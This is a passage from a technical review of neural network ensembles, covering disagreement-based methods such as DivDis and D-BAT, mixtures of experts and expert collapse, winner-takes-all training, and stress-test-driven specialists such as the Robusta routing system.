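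Results are more favourable for other tasks. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) reports that rewarding differences between internal features was effective for classifying time series. *NeuroTrails* (2025), which describes a network with several sparse output branches, found that some disagreement between branches helped but too much reduced accuracy. The branches gave conflicting predictions on 30% to 40% of test inputs early in training and on about 14.6% by the end, while accuracy rose. High disagreement can therefore mean only that the members are not yet accurate.

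Fredsgaard and Schmidt take a milder approach, with no reward for diversity. They choose training settings, such as when to stop, by the ensemble's score on held-out data instead of each member's own score, so members can be slightly worse individually if the ensemble improves. Across image, graph, table and text tasks, this generally matched or improved on tuning members individually. It helped most clearly with choosing the stopping point and adjusting confidence levels.

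### Disagreeing on inputs without labels

The rewards described so far apply to training inputs with known answers, where two classifiers can choose different labels only if at least one is wrong. Two methods from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, instead require every member to fit the training labels and reward disagreement only on unlabelled inputs from new conditions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT.

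Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label all of them correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. The two rules give different answers only when a cow stands on sand or a camel on grass, and the training data contain no such photographs.

An ordinary ensemble may not help here. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, copies trained from different seeds learn different features by chance, but networks also tend to learn simpler features over complex ones. If the background is much easier to learn than the animal, every copy may rely on the background and so fail on a cow in the desert.

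DivDis uses one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and calculate each head's ordinary classification loss.
2. Take a batch of unlabelled photographs from the new conditions and calculate how strongly the heads' predictions depend on one another.
3. Add a smaller term that keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix, so that no head labels everything a cow.
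4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of the three terms.

Step 2 measures mutual information, which is zero when knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's. Rewarding different answers alone would not be enough, because a head could reverse another head's answers while relying on the same cue. The table shows this for two heads on unlabelled photographs in which animals and backgrounds are paired at random.

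| What the heads do on the unlabelled photographs | Same answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both go by the background | 100% | 0.69 |
| One goes by the background, the other reverses its answer | 0% | 0.69 |
| One goes by the animal, the other by the background | 50% | 0 |

Minimising mutual information therefore favours the last case, where the heads use different cues. But this works perfectly only if the cues are independent in the unlabelled data. If 90% of those photographs still showed the expected background, a head that used the animal and a head that used the background would have a mutual information of 0.37. Training would keep changing the heads to reduce this value, even though they had already learned the two real cues.

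D-BAT trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second learns the same labelled data but also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, if the networks give the first class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would choose different labels if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. If both assign a 90% probability to an animal being a cow, the penalty is 1.71. If the second instead assigns 90% to camel, the penalty falls to 0.20.

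Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, rewarding disagreement makes a second network use a different cue from the first. Suppose two yes-or-no cues both match the label in training, and the first network uses only one of them. The proof requires unlabelled inputs where the cues conflict. On these inputs, the second network has to give the opposite answer to the first, which is the answer the other cue gives.

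### How well it works and how to choose the member

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph of a water bird had a water background and every land bird had a land background. On new photographs where this link did not hold, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks.

Once the heads differ, someone has to choose between them. By default, Lee and colleagues use two heads, request labels for the 16 photographs on which they disagree most, and keep the head that gets more of them right. In the simplest case, one photograph of a cow on sand could be enough. Choosing photographs at random takes more labels, because both heads give the same answer on many of them. A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at heat maps that show which part of the image each head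 relies on.

Selection alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to the ordinary ensemble, its worst-group accuracy rose only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird. DivDis got better results with 4 labels from the new conditions than two methods that retrained a model on such labels got with 128.

The advantage is smaller when the training data already contain some counterexamples. On standard Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for JTT, which trains a second time with more emphasis on examples the first model got wrong. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis reached 55.0% and JTT 81.1%.

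But JTT needed group labels, such as which background each bird was on, to choose its settings. Without them, its accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while DivDis still reached 81.0% and 55.0%. DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody has labelled the groups.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two networks on several kinds of shift. The unlabelled inputs came from the same source as the test inputs. The table shows average test accuracy, not worst-group accuracy. Where it gives the result for a single D-BAT network, that network is the one with the higher validation accuracy.

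| Test | One ordinary network | One D-BAT network | Ordinary ensemble | D-BAT ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour no longer matches the label | 12.3% | 90.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Cars and trucks, each joined to an irrelevant digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Tumours in tissue images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
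| Everyday objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.0% | 52.7% |

The gains were large for the tumour images and where colour or an attached digit had misled the ordinary network, but negligible for objects in a new visual style. For the tumours and Waterbirds, the selected network beat the D-BAT ensemble, because averaging includes the member that relies on the less useful cue. On tumour images from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best other method that used unlabelled images.

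Validation data can identify the right network only if it includes photographs in which the cues indicate different animals. If every validation photograph also showed cows on grass and camels on sand, the two networks would score the same. Choosing a specialist therefore requires some information about the new conditions.

The unlabelled inputs matter as much as the labels. When they came from a third hospital instead of the test hospital, the selected D-BAT network was 88.8% accurate, still well above the ordinary network. But in the car and truck test, replacing the unlabelled images with pictures of other objects reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%.

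D-BAT fails when a network can distinguish the training inputs from the unlabelled ones more easily than it can learn a new cue. For example, if all the unlabelled photographs were darker, the second network could classify bright photographs by their background and reverse its answer in dark ones. It would fit the training labels and disagree as required without recognising an animal. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later ran both methods with their original code and found that performance was highly sensitive to the network's design and earlier training.

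Disagreement produces a useful specialist when more than one rule fits the training labels, those rules predict different labels for the unlabelled inputs, and the network can learn the right one. If the training labels are already enough to determine which rule is correct, a member can disagree only by making errors.

Disagreement can still be useful when nobody can choose between the members, because it can indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five classes of photographs and tested them on images from other classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave a label more than 90% probability, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 70%. D-BAT slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images, from 92.0% to 91.2%.

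### Image generators and graph experts

Disagreement has a different role when many outputs are acceptable. Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averaged several models' estimates at each step. This slightly improved the training loss but did not consistently improve image quality. In one test, an ensemble of four face-generating models did not beat the best single model.

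Picking one model at random for each image gave a small benefit when the models were complementary enough. Razafindralambo and colleagues call this a mixture of experts, although it has no trained router. It doesn't need one because there is no single correct image, and it preserves differences between the models that averaging would blur.

Results for graph neural networks are more favourable to diversity. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as products linked because customers buy them together. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles*, compared 20 ways of making members differ on 14 datasets. They varied the random seed, settings, architecture or training data, and did not reward diversity. They trained the members separately, then trained a router on held-out nodes to weight their outputs.

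The more diverse a pair was, the more its accuracy generally exceeded its members' average. Ensembles of up to three members beat the strongest single model by 0.7% to 3.9%. Dividing the training data produced the most distinct members, and changing only the seed produced the least distinct.

Deng and colleagues then tested whether members trained on separate parts of the data were better on those parts. They divided the nodes in each dataset into two groups, trained one member on each group, and compared each member's accuracy on its own group with that of a single network trained on everything. The table shows the difference in percentage points for three ways of dividing the nodes.

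| How they divided the nodes | Arxiv | Squirrel | Amazon-Ratings | Penn94 | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.00 | −0.95 | −10.91 | −4.32 | −2.22 |
| By similar features | +0.79 | +0.18 | −2.37 | −4.00 | −2.12 |
| By how many neighbours share the node's label | −0.62 | +16.01 | +18.34 | +2.97 | +11.56 |

The random division shows how much giving each member less data lowers performance. Dividing by similar features made up for that loss on only two datasets. The large gains came from separating nodes whose neighbours mostly share their label from nodes whose neighbours mostly don't, because the same information has to be used in opposite ways for the two groups.

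That division requires the node's own label, which is what the system has to predict. A router for new nodes would have to guess the group from other information, so it might not achieve the gains in the last row.

Deng and colleagues also tried training every member on the full dataset first and then fine-tuning each on one group. These members complemented one another less than members trained only on their own group, but their ensembles were more accurate overall.

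## Letting members compete for the data

Competition for training data builds on what each member is already good at, whereas a reward for disagreement makes members differ regardless of their strengths. All the members answer each training input, and the one with the best answer learns most from it. A classifier that happens to be slightly better at night photographs then trains more on them and gets better still, while the others train more on something else. This divides the inputs among the members without anyone having to define the division beforehand.

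### The loss behind mixtures of experts

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described a way to train a router and its experts by competition. The goal was to avoid interference, where a network that learns several subtasks overwrites what it learned for one while training on another. Separate experts avoid this if each input changes only one or two of them.

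Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs. If expert i gives output oᵢ, the router gives it weight pᵢ, and the correct answer is d, their loss was

(d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)².

This resembles the joint training that Jeffares and colleagues studied, except that the weights depend on the input. Each expert learns to cancel the error left by the others, so many experts end up contributing to every answer. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated pᵢ as the probability of picking expert i, which means that each expert has to give the whole answer itself. For a single output, their loss is

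loss = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²).

Its gradient depends on each expert's share of the credit for the correct answer:

hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²).

The shares hᵢ add up to one. Training pushes expert i's output towards the correct answer d in proportion to hᵢ(d − oᵢ), and changes the router's score for that expert in proportion to hᵢ − pᵢ. An expert that does better than its weight pᵢ suggests therefore gets more weight on similar inputs.

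Suppose the router gives experts A and B equal weight, and A is off by 1 while B is off by 3. A's share is 0.982 and B's is 0.018. The push on A is 0.982 × 1 = 0.982 and the push on B is 0.018 × 3 = 0.054, so the push on A is about 18 times as large, even though A's error is smaller. The router's score for A also rises, and its score for B falls.

A simpler loss, Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)², also makes each expert give the whole answer, but its push on each expert is 2pᵢ(d − oᵢ), which is 1 for A and 3 for B, so the worse expert would learn faster. Jacobs and colleagues found that this loss worked in practice but the logarithmic one worked better.

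They tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, using two sound frequencies per recording. Each expert could only separate vowels with a straight line. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise line. They began to diverge once one of them received slightly more error from one pair of similar vowels, and different experts ended up separating different pairs. This division made learning faster but did not improve accuracy. A mixture of four experts trained in 1,124 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 for a single network of similar size, and both classified 90% of the test recordings correctly.

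Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found a gain in accuracy on a harder version of the task with ten vowels. They trained on 65 speakers and tested on the other 10, repeating this for 20 different test groups. In some experiments, they added information about the speaker. They gave it to the single network along with the rest of the input, but in the mixtures they gave it only to the router.

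| Information added | Mixture's error | Single network's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Whether the speaker is a man, woman or child | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| The range of the speaker's frequencies | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Both | 6.2% | 16.1% |

The single networks did worse on their own training data than the mixtures did on new speakers, so overfitting does not explain the difference. But the last row partly reflects a different training procedure. Nowlan and Hinton first trained three experts using one cue, then copied them and specialised the copies using the other cue, which is difficult to do with a single network.

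When the router received only sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position. When it also received the speaker's identity, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

### Winner takes all

A stricter version trains only the best member on each input. If member k gives answer f_k(x) and ℓ measures its error, the loss is

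loss = min over k of ℓ(f_k(x), y).

The logarithmic loss turns into this one if each expert's answer is assumed to contain less and less noise, because the best expert's share of the credit then approaches one. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) describes the strict version as the basis of multiple choice learning, a family of methods for tasks where one input can have several plausible answers. To get a single answer from the members, the procedure also needs a router:

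1. Start several members with different random weights.
2. Calculate every member's answer to each training input.
3. Assign each input to the member with the smallest error.
4. Train each member only on the inputs assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the assignments settle.
6. Train a router to predict from an input which member it belongs to.

Step 6 is necessary because step 3 uses the correct answers, which the system will not have in use.

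A toy example has four data points. The points at x = 1 and x = 2 follow the rule y = 2x, and those at x = −1 and x = −2 follow y = −x. Models A and B are straight lines through the origin, so each has only a slope to learn. In each round, a model moves its slope halfway to the best value for the points it won. The table shows two runs with different starting slopes. The error is the better model's squared error on each point, averaged over the four points.

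| Round | Run 1: A | Run 1: B | Run 1: error | Run 2: A | Run 2: B | Run 2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.60 | 1.10 | 5.00 | 6.53 |
| 1 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 1.70 | −0.70 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 5.00 | 5.68 |
| 3 | 1.85 | −0.85 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 5.00 | 5.64 |

In the first run, A starts slightly closer to a slope of 2 and B slightly closer to −1. Each wins the points that follow one rule and soon learns that rule. A router can then choose between them by checking whether x is positive. In the second run, B starts so far from both rules that A wins every point. A moves towards a slope of 0.5, the best compromise for a single line, and B never trains.

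If both rules applied to the same values of x, A and B could still learn one rule each. But no router could determine from x which rule applied, so the system could not use the members' stable strengths.

In *Active Partitioning*, Tacke, Cyron and colleagues (2024) make two additions to the six-step procedure. They regularly train a new model on the points with the worst predictions, and add it if it predicts those points better than the existing models. They also remove a model if the total error without it would be less than 1.8 times the error with it. Their method could therefore fix the second run by replacing B with a model trained on points that A predicts badly. The router is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws boundaries between groups of points.

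After finding a division, Tacke and colleagues trained a new expert on each part and compared the whole system with a single network that could have as many weights as all the experts together. They repeated the comparison ten times on each of 25 datasets. The divided system was clearly better on six. It reduced the error by orders of magnitude on two of these, which were functions they had designed with distinct sections. On the other four, it reduced the error by 54% for measurements of how a porous material deforms under stress, 53% for energy efficiency, 14% for car insurance risk and 8% for students' grades.

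Tacke and colleagues chose these six datasets by their results, so the smaller gains could be partly luck. The divided system generally did better on datasets where the procedure found more parts. The researchers think a single network has the advantage when a dataset has only one pattern or its patterns overlap, because it can learn from all the data. Deng and colleagues' graph experts also lost accuracy when a random division gave each expert less data.

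### Collapse and balancing losses

The second toy run is a small case of collapse, in which a few members take nearly all the data. A router can make collapse worse by sending more inputs to an expert that starts out slightly better by luck. The extra training improves that expert further, so the router sends it even more. The other experts hardly train and have little chance to catch up. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists collapse among the main problems of learned routing, along with unstable training and overfitting.

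Unused experts are not always a problem. In Jacobs and colleagues' mixtures of four or eight experts, only two or three ended up with more than a negligible weight, but the task was simple enough for them to handle. Nowlan and Hinton think dropping unneeded experts helped their mixtures do well on new speakers. Collapse does harm when the remaining experts have to cover more kinds of input than they can handle well.

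*Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) measures collapse by counting how often each member gives the best answer on held-out data. Roughly equal counts mean there is no collapse. The paper's audio experiments showed no collapse, even with ordinary winner-takes-all training, so competition can lead to collapse but doesn't always.

Annealing is one way to reduce the risk. It starts with mild competition, so that every member learns something from each input, and gradually makes the competition stricter. With annealing, B would have received some training in the second toy run before A could take every point. *Compote* (2026) applies annealing to recommender systems and shows that it eventually leads to the winner-takes-all loss.

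Another is a balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, calculate the average weight uₘ that each of M experts receives over a batch of inputs, then add

0.2 × (Σuₘ² − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

to the loss. The fraction is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and 1 when a single expert receives everything. With four experts at 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.36, so the penalty is 0.072. This does not guarantee even use. The image classifiers that Veselý and Jitaru trained still used their experts less evenly on held-out data than the models for numerical tasks did.

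Balancing keeps experts in training, but it does not make them specialise. A router that assigned inputs at random would have perfectly balanced experts that all learned the same thing. Balancing can also work against dividing the inputs by kind. If 70% of inputs are of one kind and there are four equally used experts, at least three have to handle that kind. Some language models therefore have shared experts that process every token, so that the other experts do not all have to learn basics such as grammar. Some are also trained with a small adjustment to the router's scores, in place of the penalty, that makes it pick underused experts more often.

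### Whether training finds the right division

The rule-based data that Mittal and colleagues generated make it possible to compare a learned division with the right one. In the simplest version, each input is two numbers and a label that identifies the rule. Each rule multiplies the numbers by its own constants and adds the results, so one rule might be 3x₁ − x₂ and another x₁ + 2x₂. Other versions use rules suited to attention and recurrent networks, which process sequences.

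They compared four systems:

| System | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Single network | No built-in division |
| Ordinary mixture | Learns to weight the experts from the whole input |
| Label-only mixture | Learns to weight the experts from the rule's label alone |
| Perfect division | Always uses one fixed expert for each rule |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, using 2 to 32 rules and five network sizes. The models predicted either a number or a yes-or-no answer. They ran each combination with five random sets of rules and five random seeds. Every training step used new data, so no expert could run short of examples.

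Systems with perfect division gave the best results in most comparisons on ordinary test data, and they also learned faster. The benefit was large mainly when there were many rules. With only a few rules, a single network often did about as well, and sometimes better. The ordinary mixture generally beat the single network, but often only slightly.

The ordinary mixture fell short because it did not find the right division, even though every input stated which rule applied. The label-only mixture did better, so part of the difficulty came from giving the router the two numbers as well as the label. But the label-only mixture still specialised far less than the perfect system.

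Mittal and colleagues measured collapse by multiplying the least-used expert's share of the inputs by the number of experts and subtracting the result from one. With four experts, the score is 0 if each handles a quarter of the inputs and 0.8 if the least-used one handles 5%. Collapse increased and specialisation worsened as the number of rules grew, which is when a good division would have helped most. Random routing showed no collapse but specialised poorly, as expected.

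These results apply to fairly plain training, since Mittal and colleagues used generic, untuned settings. They suggest balancing losses and different training schedules as possible remedies. They always used as many experts as rules, so the results do not cover cases where a designer has to guess that number.

Later theory helps explain the failure. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) point out that a modular design guarantees that the parts can be combined but not that they will specialise. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) prove that a mixture of experts can find a hidden division in the data if it is trained in stages.

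In their setting, each input belongs to one of several clusters, and its answer is the sum of a function specific to that cluster and a function g shared by the whole dataset. The weight on g differs in size and sign between clusters, and the weights sum to zero. With two clusters, for example, the answers might include +g in the first and −g in the second. A single network trained on all the data gets contradictory signals about g. Kawata and colleagues prove that in some cases such a network almost never learns g.

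The mixture learns in four stages:

1. The experts train before the router has learned anything. Small random differences between them grow until each has partly learned one cluster.
2. The router trains, using the differences between experts to learn which cluster each expert suits.
3. The experts start again from random weights and train only on the inputs the router sends them. Within one cluster, the signal for g no longer cancels.
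4. A final step fits the experts' output layers.

The first stage has to be long because the router cannot learn to tell the experts apart until they differ. In a simulation with two clusters and eight experts, Kawata and colleagues trained the experts for 3.5 million steps, then the router for 300 steps. Mittal and colleagues trained routers and experts together from the beginning, which may be one reason their mixtures divided the rules so poorly.

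Several experts may suit the same cluster, and the number varies by chance. If the router picked a fixed number of experts, it could include unsuitable ones for some clusters and leave suitable ones untrained for others. In the last two stages, Kawata and colleagues therefore have the router use every expert whose score is above zero. Their proof assumes that a simple linear router can recognise the clusters, which may not be true of real data.

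### Competing forecasters

Li tested competition in six forecasting domains: cryptocurrency, commodities, weather, sunlight, taxi traffic and air quality. In each domain, eight learners chose among five fixed forecasting methods, such as repeating the last value or following the trend. Conditions alternated between regimes, for example clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. Each round worked as follows:

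1. The system picked a regime at random.
2. Each learner chose a method, based on its own record of what had worked in that regime.
3. The learner with the highest reward won. Only the winner updated its record and increased the share of its activity assigned to that regime.

Li also gave learners a bonus for doing well in the regime where they were most active. The specialisation index averaged 0.75 with this bonus and 0.33 without it, compared with 0.13 for random choices. So competition alone produced some specialisation, but about two-thirds of the rise above the random level came from the bonus. Because the bonus directly rewards a learner for staying in its niche, 0.33 is better evidence for the effect of competition, although Li calls the bonus an accelerant and not the cause.

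Li defined the regimes by hand, using simple rules such as volatility thresholds, and each learner kept a separate record for each regime. Using those records required knowing the current regime. The learners therefore divided a known list of conditions among themselves, which is easier than finding the conditions in unlabelled data.

Li reports that the competing learners performed 26.5% better on average than a uniform population, in which every learner used the method that worked best overall, whatever the regime. The gain could therefore come from having different specialists, from changing methods when the regime changes, or from both. A single learner could also change methods with the regime, without a population of specialists. The table shows the scores Li assigns to two of the cryptocurrency methods in a worked example. The averages assume that all regimes are equally common.

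| Method | Rising | Falling | Sideways | Volatile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the long-term trend | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Expect a return to the average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| Use the better of the two in each regime | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.825 |

None of the other three methods averages more than 0.625. A single program that looked up the regime and switched methods would therefore score 32% higher than the best fixed method, without competition or specialised learners. Li acknowledges not comparing the results with perfect switching or with an ensemble whose members do not compete. Without these comparisons, the 26.5% figure does not show that specialisation itself improved the forecasts.

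The results for individual domains also give little sign that more specialisation brings a larger gain. Air quality had the highest specialisation index, 0.83, but the smallest improvement, 9.9%. Cryptocurrency had an index of 0.79 and an improvement of 41.6%.

### Using several routers

If the router is the weak point of a specialised system, an ensemble of routers might make fewer mistakes. Veselý and Jitaru tested this with mixtures of 2 to 32 small experts. Each router assigned a weight to every expert, and the system averaged the weights across routers. The systems classified CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, and predicted bicycle rentals and energy production.

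Adding routers reduced the error on held-out data for three of the four tasks. The largest reduction was about 10%, for bicycle rentals, and using more than about 16 routers brought little further improvement. For house numbers, using one router instead of none improved results by 20%, but adding more did not consistently help. Learned routing did better on all four tasks than giving every expert equal weight, as an ordinary ensemble does.

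Veselý and Jitaru explain the gain by applying a version of Krogh and Vedelsby's formula to the predictions the system would make with each router alone. As they added routers, the spread of these predictions grew while their average loss stayed about the same. But the experts became less accurate, which offset part of the benefit. Veselý and Jitaru suspect that the way the routers distributed the training data led to some form of overfitting.

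Rewarding the routers for choosing experts with different predictions improved average results by about 5% on three tasks. Rewarding differences between the routers' own proposals had no consistent effect, because each router's loss of accuracy roughly cancelled the benefit of the extra diversity.

Veselý and Jitaru conclude that the gains probably do not justify training so many extra networks. Their experiments leave open whether several routers would be more reliable than one on unfamiliar inputs, where routing mistakes could do more harm.

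### Accuracy under shift

Most of these experiments measured average error on inputs similar to the training data. Mittal and colleagues tested distribution shift, but Tacke and colleagues, Veselý and Jitaru, and Li did not. None of the four studies measured worst-group accuracy or robustness to attack.

Mittal and colleagues tested two simple shifts. They increased the spread of the input numbers and, for networks that process sequences, changed the sequence length. The results resembled those on ordinary data. Perfect division helped, especially with many rules, while the ordinary mixtures usually had only a small advantage over single networks. But these shifts left the rules and their labels unchanged, so a system with perfect division could still match each input to the right expert.

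Dividing a system to match the structure of its task can help it handle new combinations of familiar features. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained networks to reproduce a bell-shaped surface in two quadrants of a circle, then tested them in the other two. A network with separate channels built in had almost the same error in the new quadrants as in the familiar ones. The surface's height is a function of x multiplied by a function of y, so a network that learns the two functions separately can combine them at new points. As with perfect division in Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the designers built in the division.

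Evidence on learned divisions is mixed. According to *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), several experiments have found that modular networks do better on inputs unlike their training data, but learned routing has also led to unstable training and collapse. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* cites a 2022 result in which choosing experts separately for each token made language models worse on text from unfamiliar domains. It attributes this kind of failure to overfitting, since an expert trained on a small subset of the data can learn the noise in that subset.

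Competition can also leave members with large errors that the average error on familiar data does not reveal. Under the winner-takes-all rule, a member never trains on inputs that another member handles better, so nothing limits its error on them. In the toy example, suppose A has fully learned the slope of 2 and B the slope of −1. With perfect routing, the average squared error is 0, compared with 5.6 for the best single line. If the router always picks the wrong model, the error is 22.5, four times that of the single line. The divided system therefore beats the single line only if the router is wrong on less than a quarter of inputs, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly over the points. A shift that makes the router less accurate could push its mistakes above a quarter even if both models still fit their own rules perfectly.

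## Finding failures by stress test and training a specialist for each

When members compete for data, each ends up with the inputs it happens to handle best, so the regions need not match the places where the whole system fails. Engineers can instead look for failures first and train a member for each kind. The procedure is a loop:

1. Run a base model on a stress test, using inputs that an engineer, a search program or an attacker has chosen to make it fail.
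2. Group the failures into regions whose inputs share a feature.
3. Train a member for each region.
4. Choose which member handles each new input.
5. Test the whole system again, and add members for any new failure regions.

Step 5 is necessary because a new member can fail on inputs that the base model handled well, and a router can send it inputs from outside its region.

The loop can greatly reduce error on the worst group while barely changing the average. Suppose 5% of a classifier's inputs are night photographs. The base model gets 40% of them wrong, but only 4% of the others. A night specialist gets 10% of night photographs wrong and 30% of the others. If the router sends 90% of night photographs and 5% of the others to the specialist, the error on night photographs falls from 40% to 13%, but the overall error only from 5.8% to 5.7%. If it sends 10% of the others to the specialist,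 the overall error rises to 6.9%. False alarms matter more when the group is rarer, because there are more ordinary inputs to misroute.

### Boosting and specialists for similar classes

Boosting is an early method that trains later members to focus on earlier members' errors. In AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire developed in the 1990s, the members train one after another, and each training example has a weight. Suppose there are ten examples with equal weights of 0.1, and the first member gets two of them wrong. AdaBoost doubles the weights of those two, halves the other eight, and rescales them all to add up to 1. The two examples now weigh 0.25 each, half the total between them, so mistakes on them add much more to the second member's training error than mistakes on the others. At the end, all members vote, and the votes of more accurate members count for more.

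Boosting leaves out two steps of the loop. It doesn't group errors by what they have in common, so a mislabelled photograph gains weight just as a difficult one does. It also has no router, so each member's vote has the same weight on every input, including inputs unlike the errors it trained on.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) started with a generalist that sorted photographs into about 15,000 classes, and grouped classes that it tended to predict together, such as different kinds of bridge. They then trained 61 specialists, each on 300 classes, with all the remaining classes merged into one. The generalist's top prediction determined which specialists to use. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.1%. This routing takes little compute, but it can't select the right specialist if the generalist's top prediction belongs to the wrong group.

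### Robusta

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) tests the loop on computer networks. Its system, Robusta, uses a language model to write a separate routing algorithm for each failure region. The ensemble members are programs, and writing them replaces training.

The task is to carry as much traffic as possible over links with limited capacity. Computing the best routes is slow, so operators use heuristics, faster algorithms that give approximate answers. The experiment's base algorithm is a heuristic from Microsoft that "pins" each small demand to its shortest path, then computes the best routes for the large ones.

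A small example shows how pinning can fail. One-way links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a longer path from A to C can carry 50. Suppose the heuristic pins any demand of 60 units or less. The table compares this heuristic with a simple alternative that handles the largest demands first and gives each one the shortest path with room for it.

| Demands | Pinning | Largest first | Best possible |
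|---|---|---|---|
| A to B: 100, B to C: 100, A to C: 50 | 150 | 250 | 250 |
| A to B: 60, B to C: 60, A to C: 100 | 210 | 100 | 210 |

In the first row, pinning does badly because it sends the small demand through B, which takes half the capacity of both main links, while the alternative is perfect. In the second row, the alternative does badly because it fills both links with the large demand and leaves no room for the others, and pinning is perfect.

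Robusta finds such cases with an analyser called MetaOpt. MetaOpt takes mathematical descriptions of the heuristic and the best solution, and searches for the demands that produce the largest difference between them. A second tool, XPlain, extends this search from single cases to whole regions. It also identifies decisions on which the two differ, such as sending a demand through a congested point instead of around it. A language model turns these differences into suggestions, then writes new algorithms for each region.

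In one region, a few large demands share bottlenecks with many small ones, and the specialist allocates capacity to the large demands first. Karimi and colleagues also print code for an improved algorithm for their first region. It works from the largest demand to the smallest, trying up to three short paths for each. It then finds up to three links that are more than 80% full and computes the best routes for the part of the network around each. The algorithm removed the whole shortfall on both the training and the held-out samples.

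The specialist for large demands is slower than pinning, and its mistakes do more harm because they affect large demands, so it is worth using only in its own region. An operator can check whether the current demands fall in that region, or run several algorithms in parallel and keep the best result.

Karimi and colleagues tested Robusta on a network with 20 nodes and 30 links, using five regions and OpenAI's o4-mini as the language model. They compared it with FunSearch, an evolutionary method in which a language model repeatedly combines and changes algorithms, and the search keeps those that score best on sample inputs. They ran each experiment 20 times and evaluated the results on 1,500 held-out samples. The table gives each method's shortfall from the best possible routing as a percentage of the base algorithm's shortfall.

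| Method | Worst shortfall | Average shortfall | Running time compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robusta | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1.00 times |
| FunSearch | 14% | 2.07% | 0.96 times |

### What accounts for the improvement

These results don't show how much the regional specialists contributed, because Robusta also searched with samples chosen to be difficult and gave suggestions to the language model. Both changes help even when the search produces a single algorithm. In one set of experiments, choosing difficult samples improved the worst case by at least 20% in a single step of the search, and suggestions improved it further.

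The separate test comparing regional algorithms with a single algorithm is better evidence for specialisation. Karimi and colleagues used FunSearch to write either one algorithm for all inputs or one for each region. The regional algorithms had a smaller worst shortfall on held-out samples, but the researchers plot this result without stating its size. They also don't say whether the single search had as many attempts as the regional searches combined, so part of the advantage could come from more searching.

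Another limitation is that Robusta in effect skips step 5. MetaOpt needs a mathematical description of the algorithm it analyses, and the language models could not supply one for the code they wrote. The team therefore found the regions and difficult samples once, using the base algorithm, and reused them throughout. The 0.5% shortfall shows that the new algorithms handle the base algorithm's failures, but not whether they have failures of their own. Similarly, an engineer who tested only the first row of the small example would conclude that starting with the largest demand always works.

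Results were weaker on a larger network with 196 nodes and 486 links. The base algorithm's worst shortfall there was 46%, and an algorithm developed on the smaller network reduced it to 27%.

### Complementary algorithms and repeated testing

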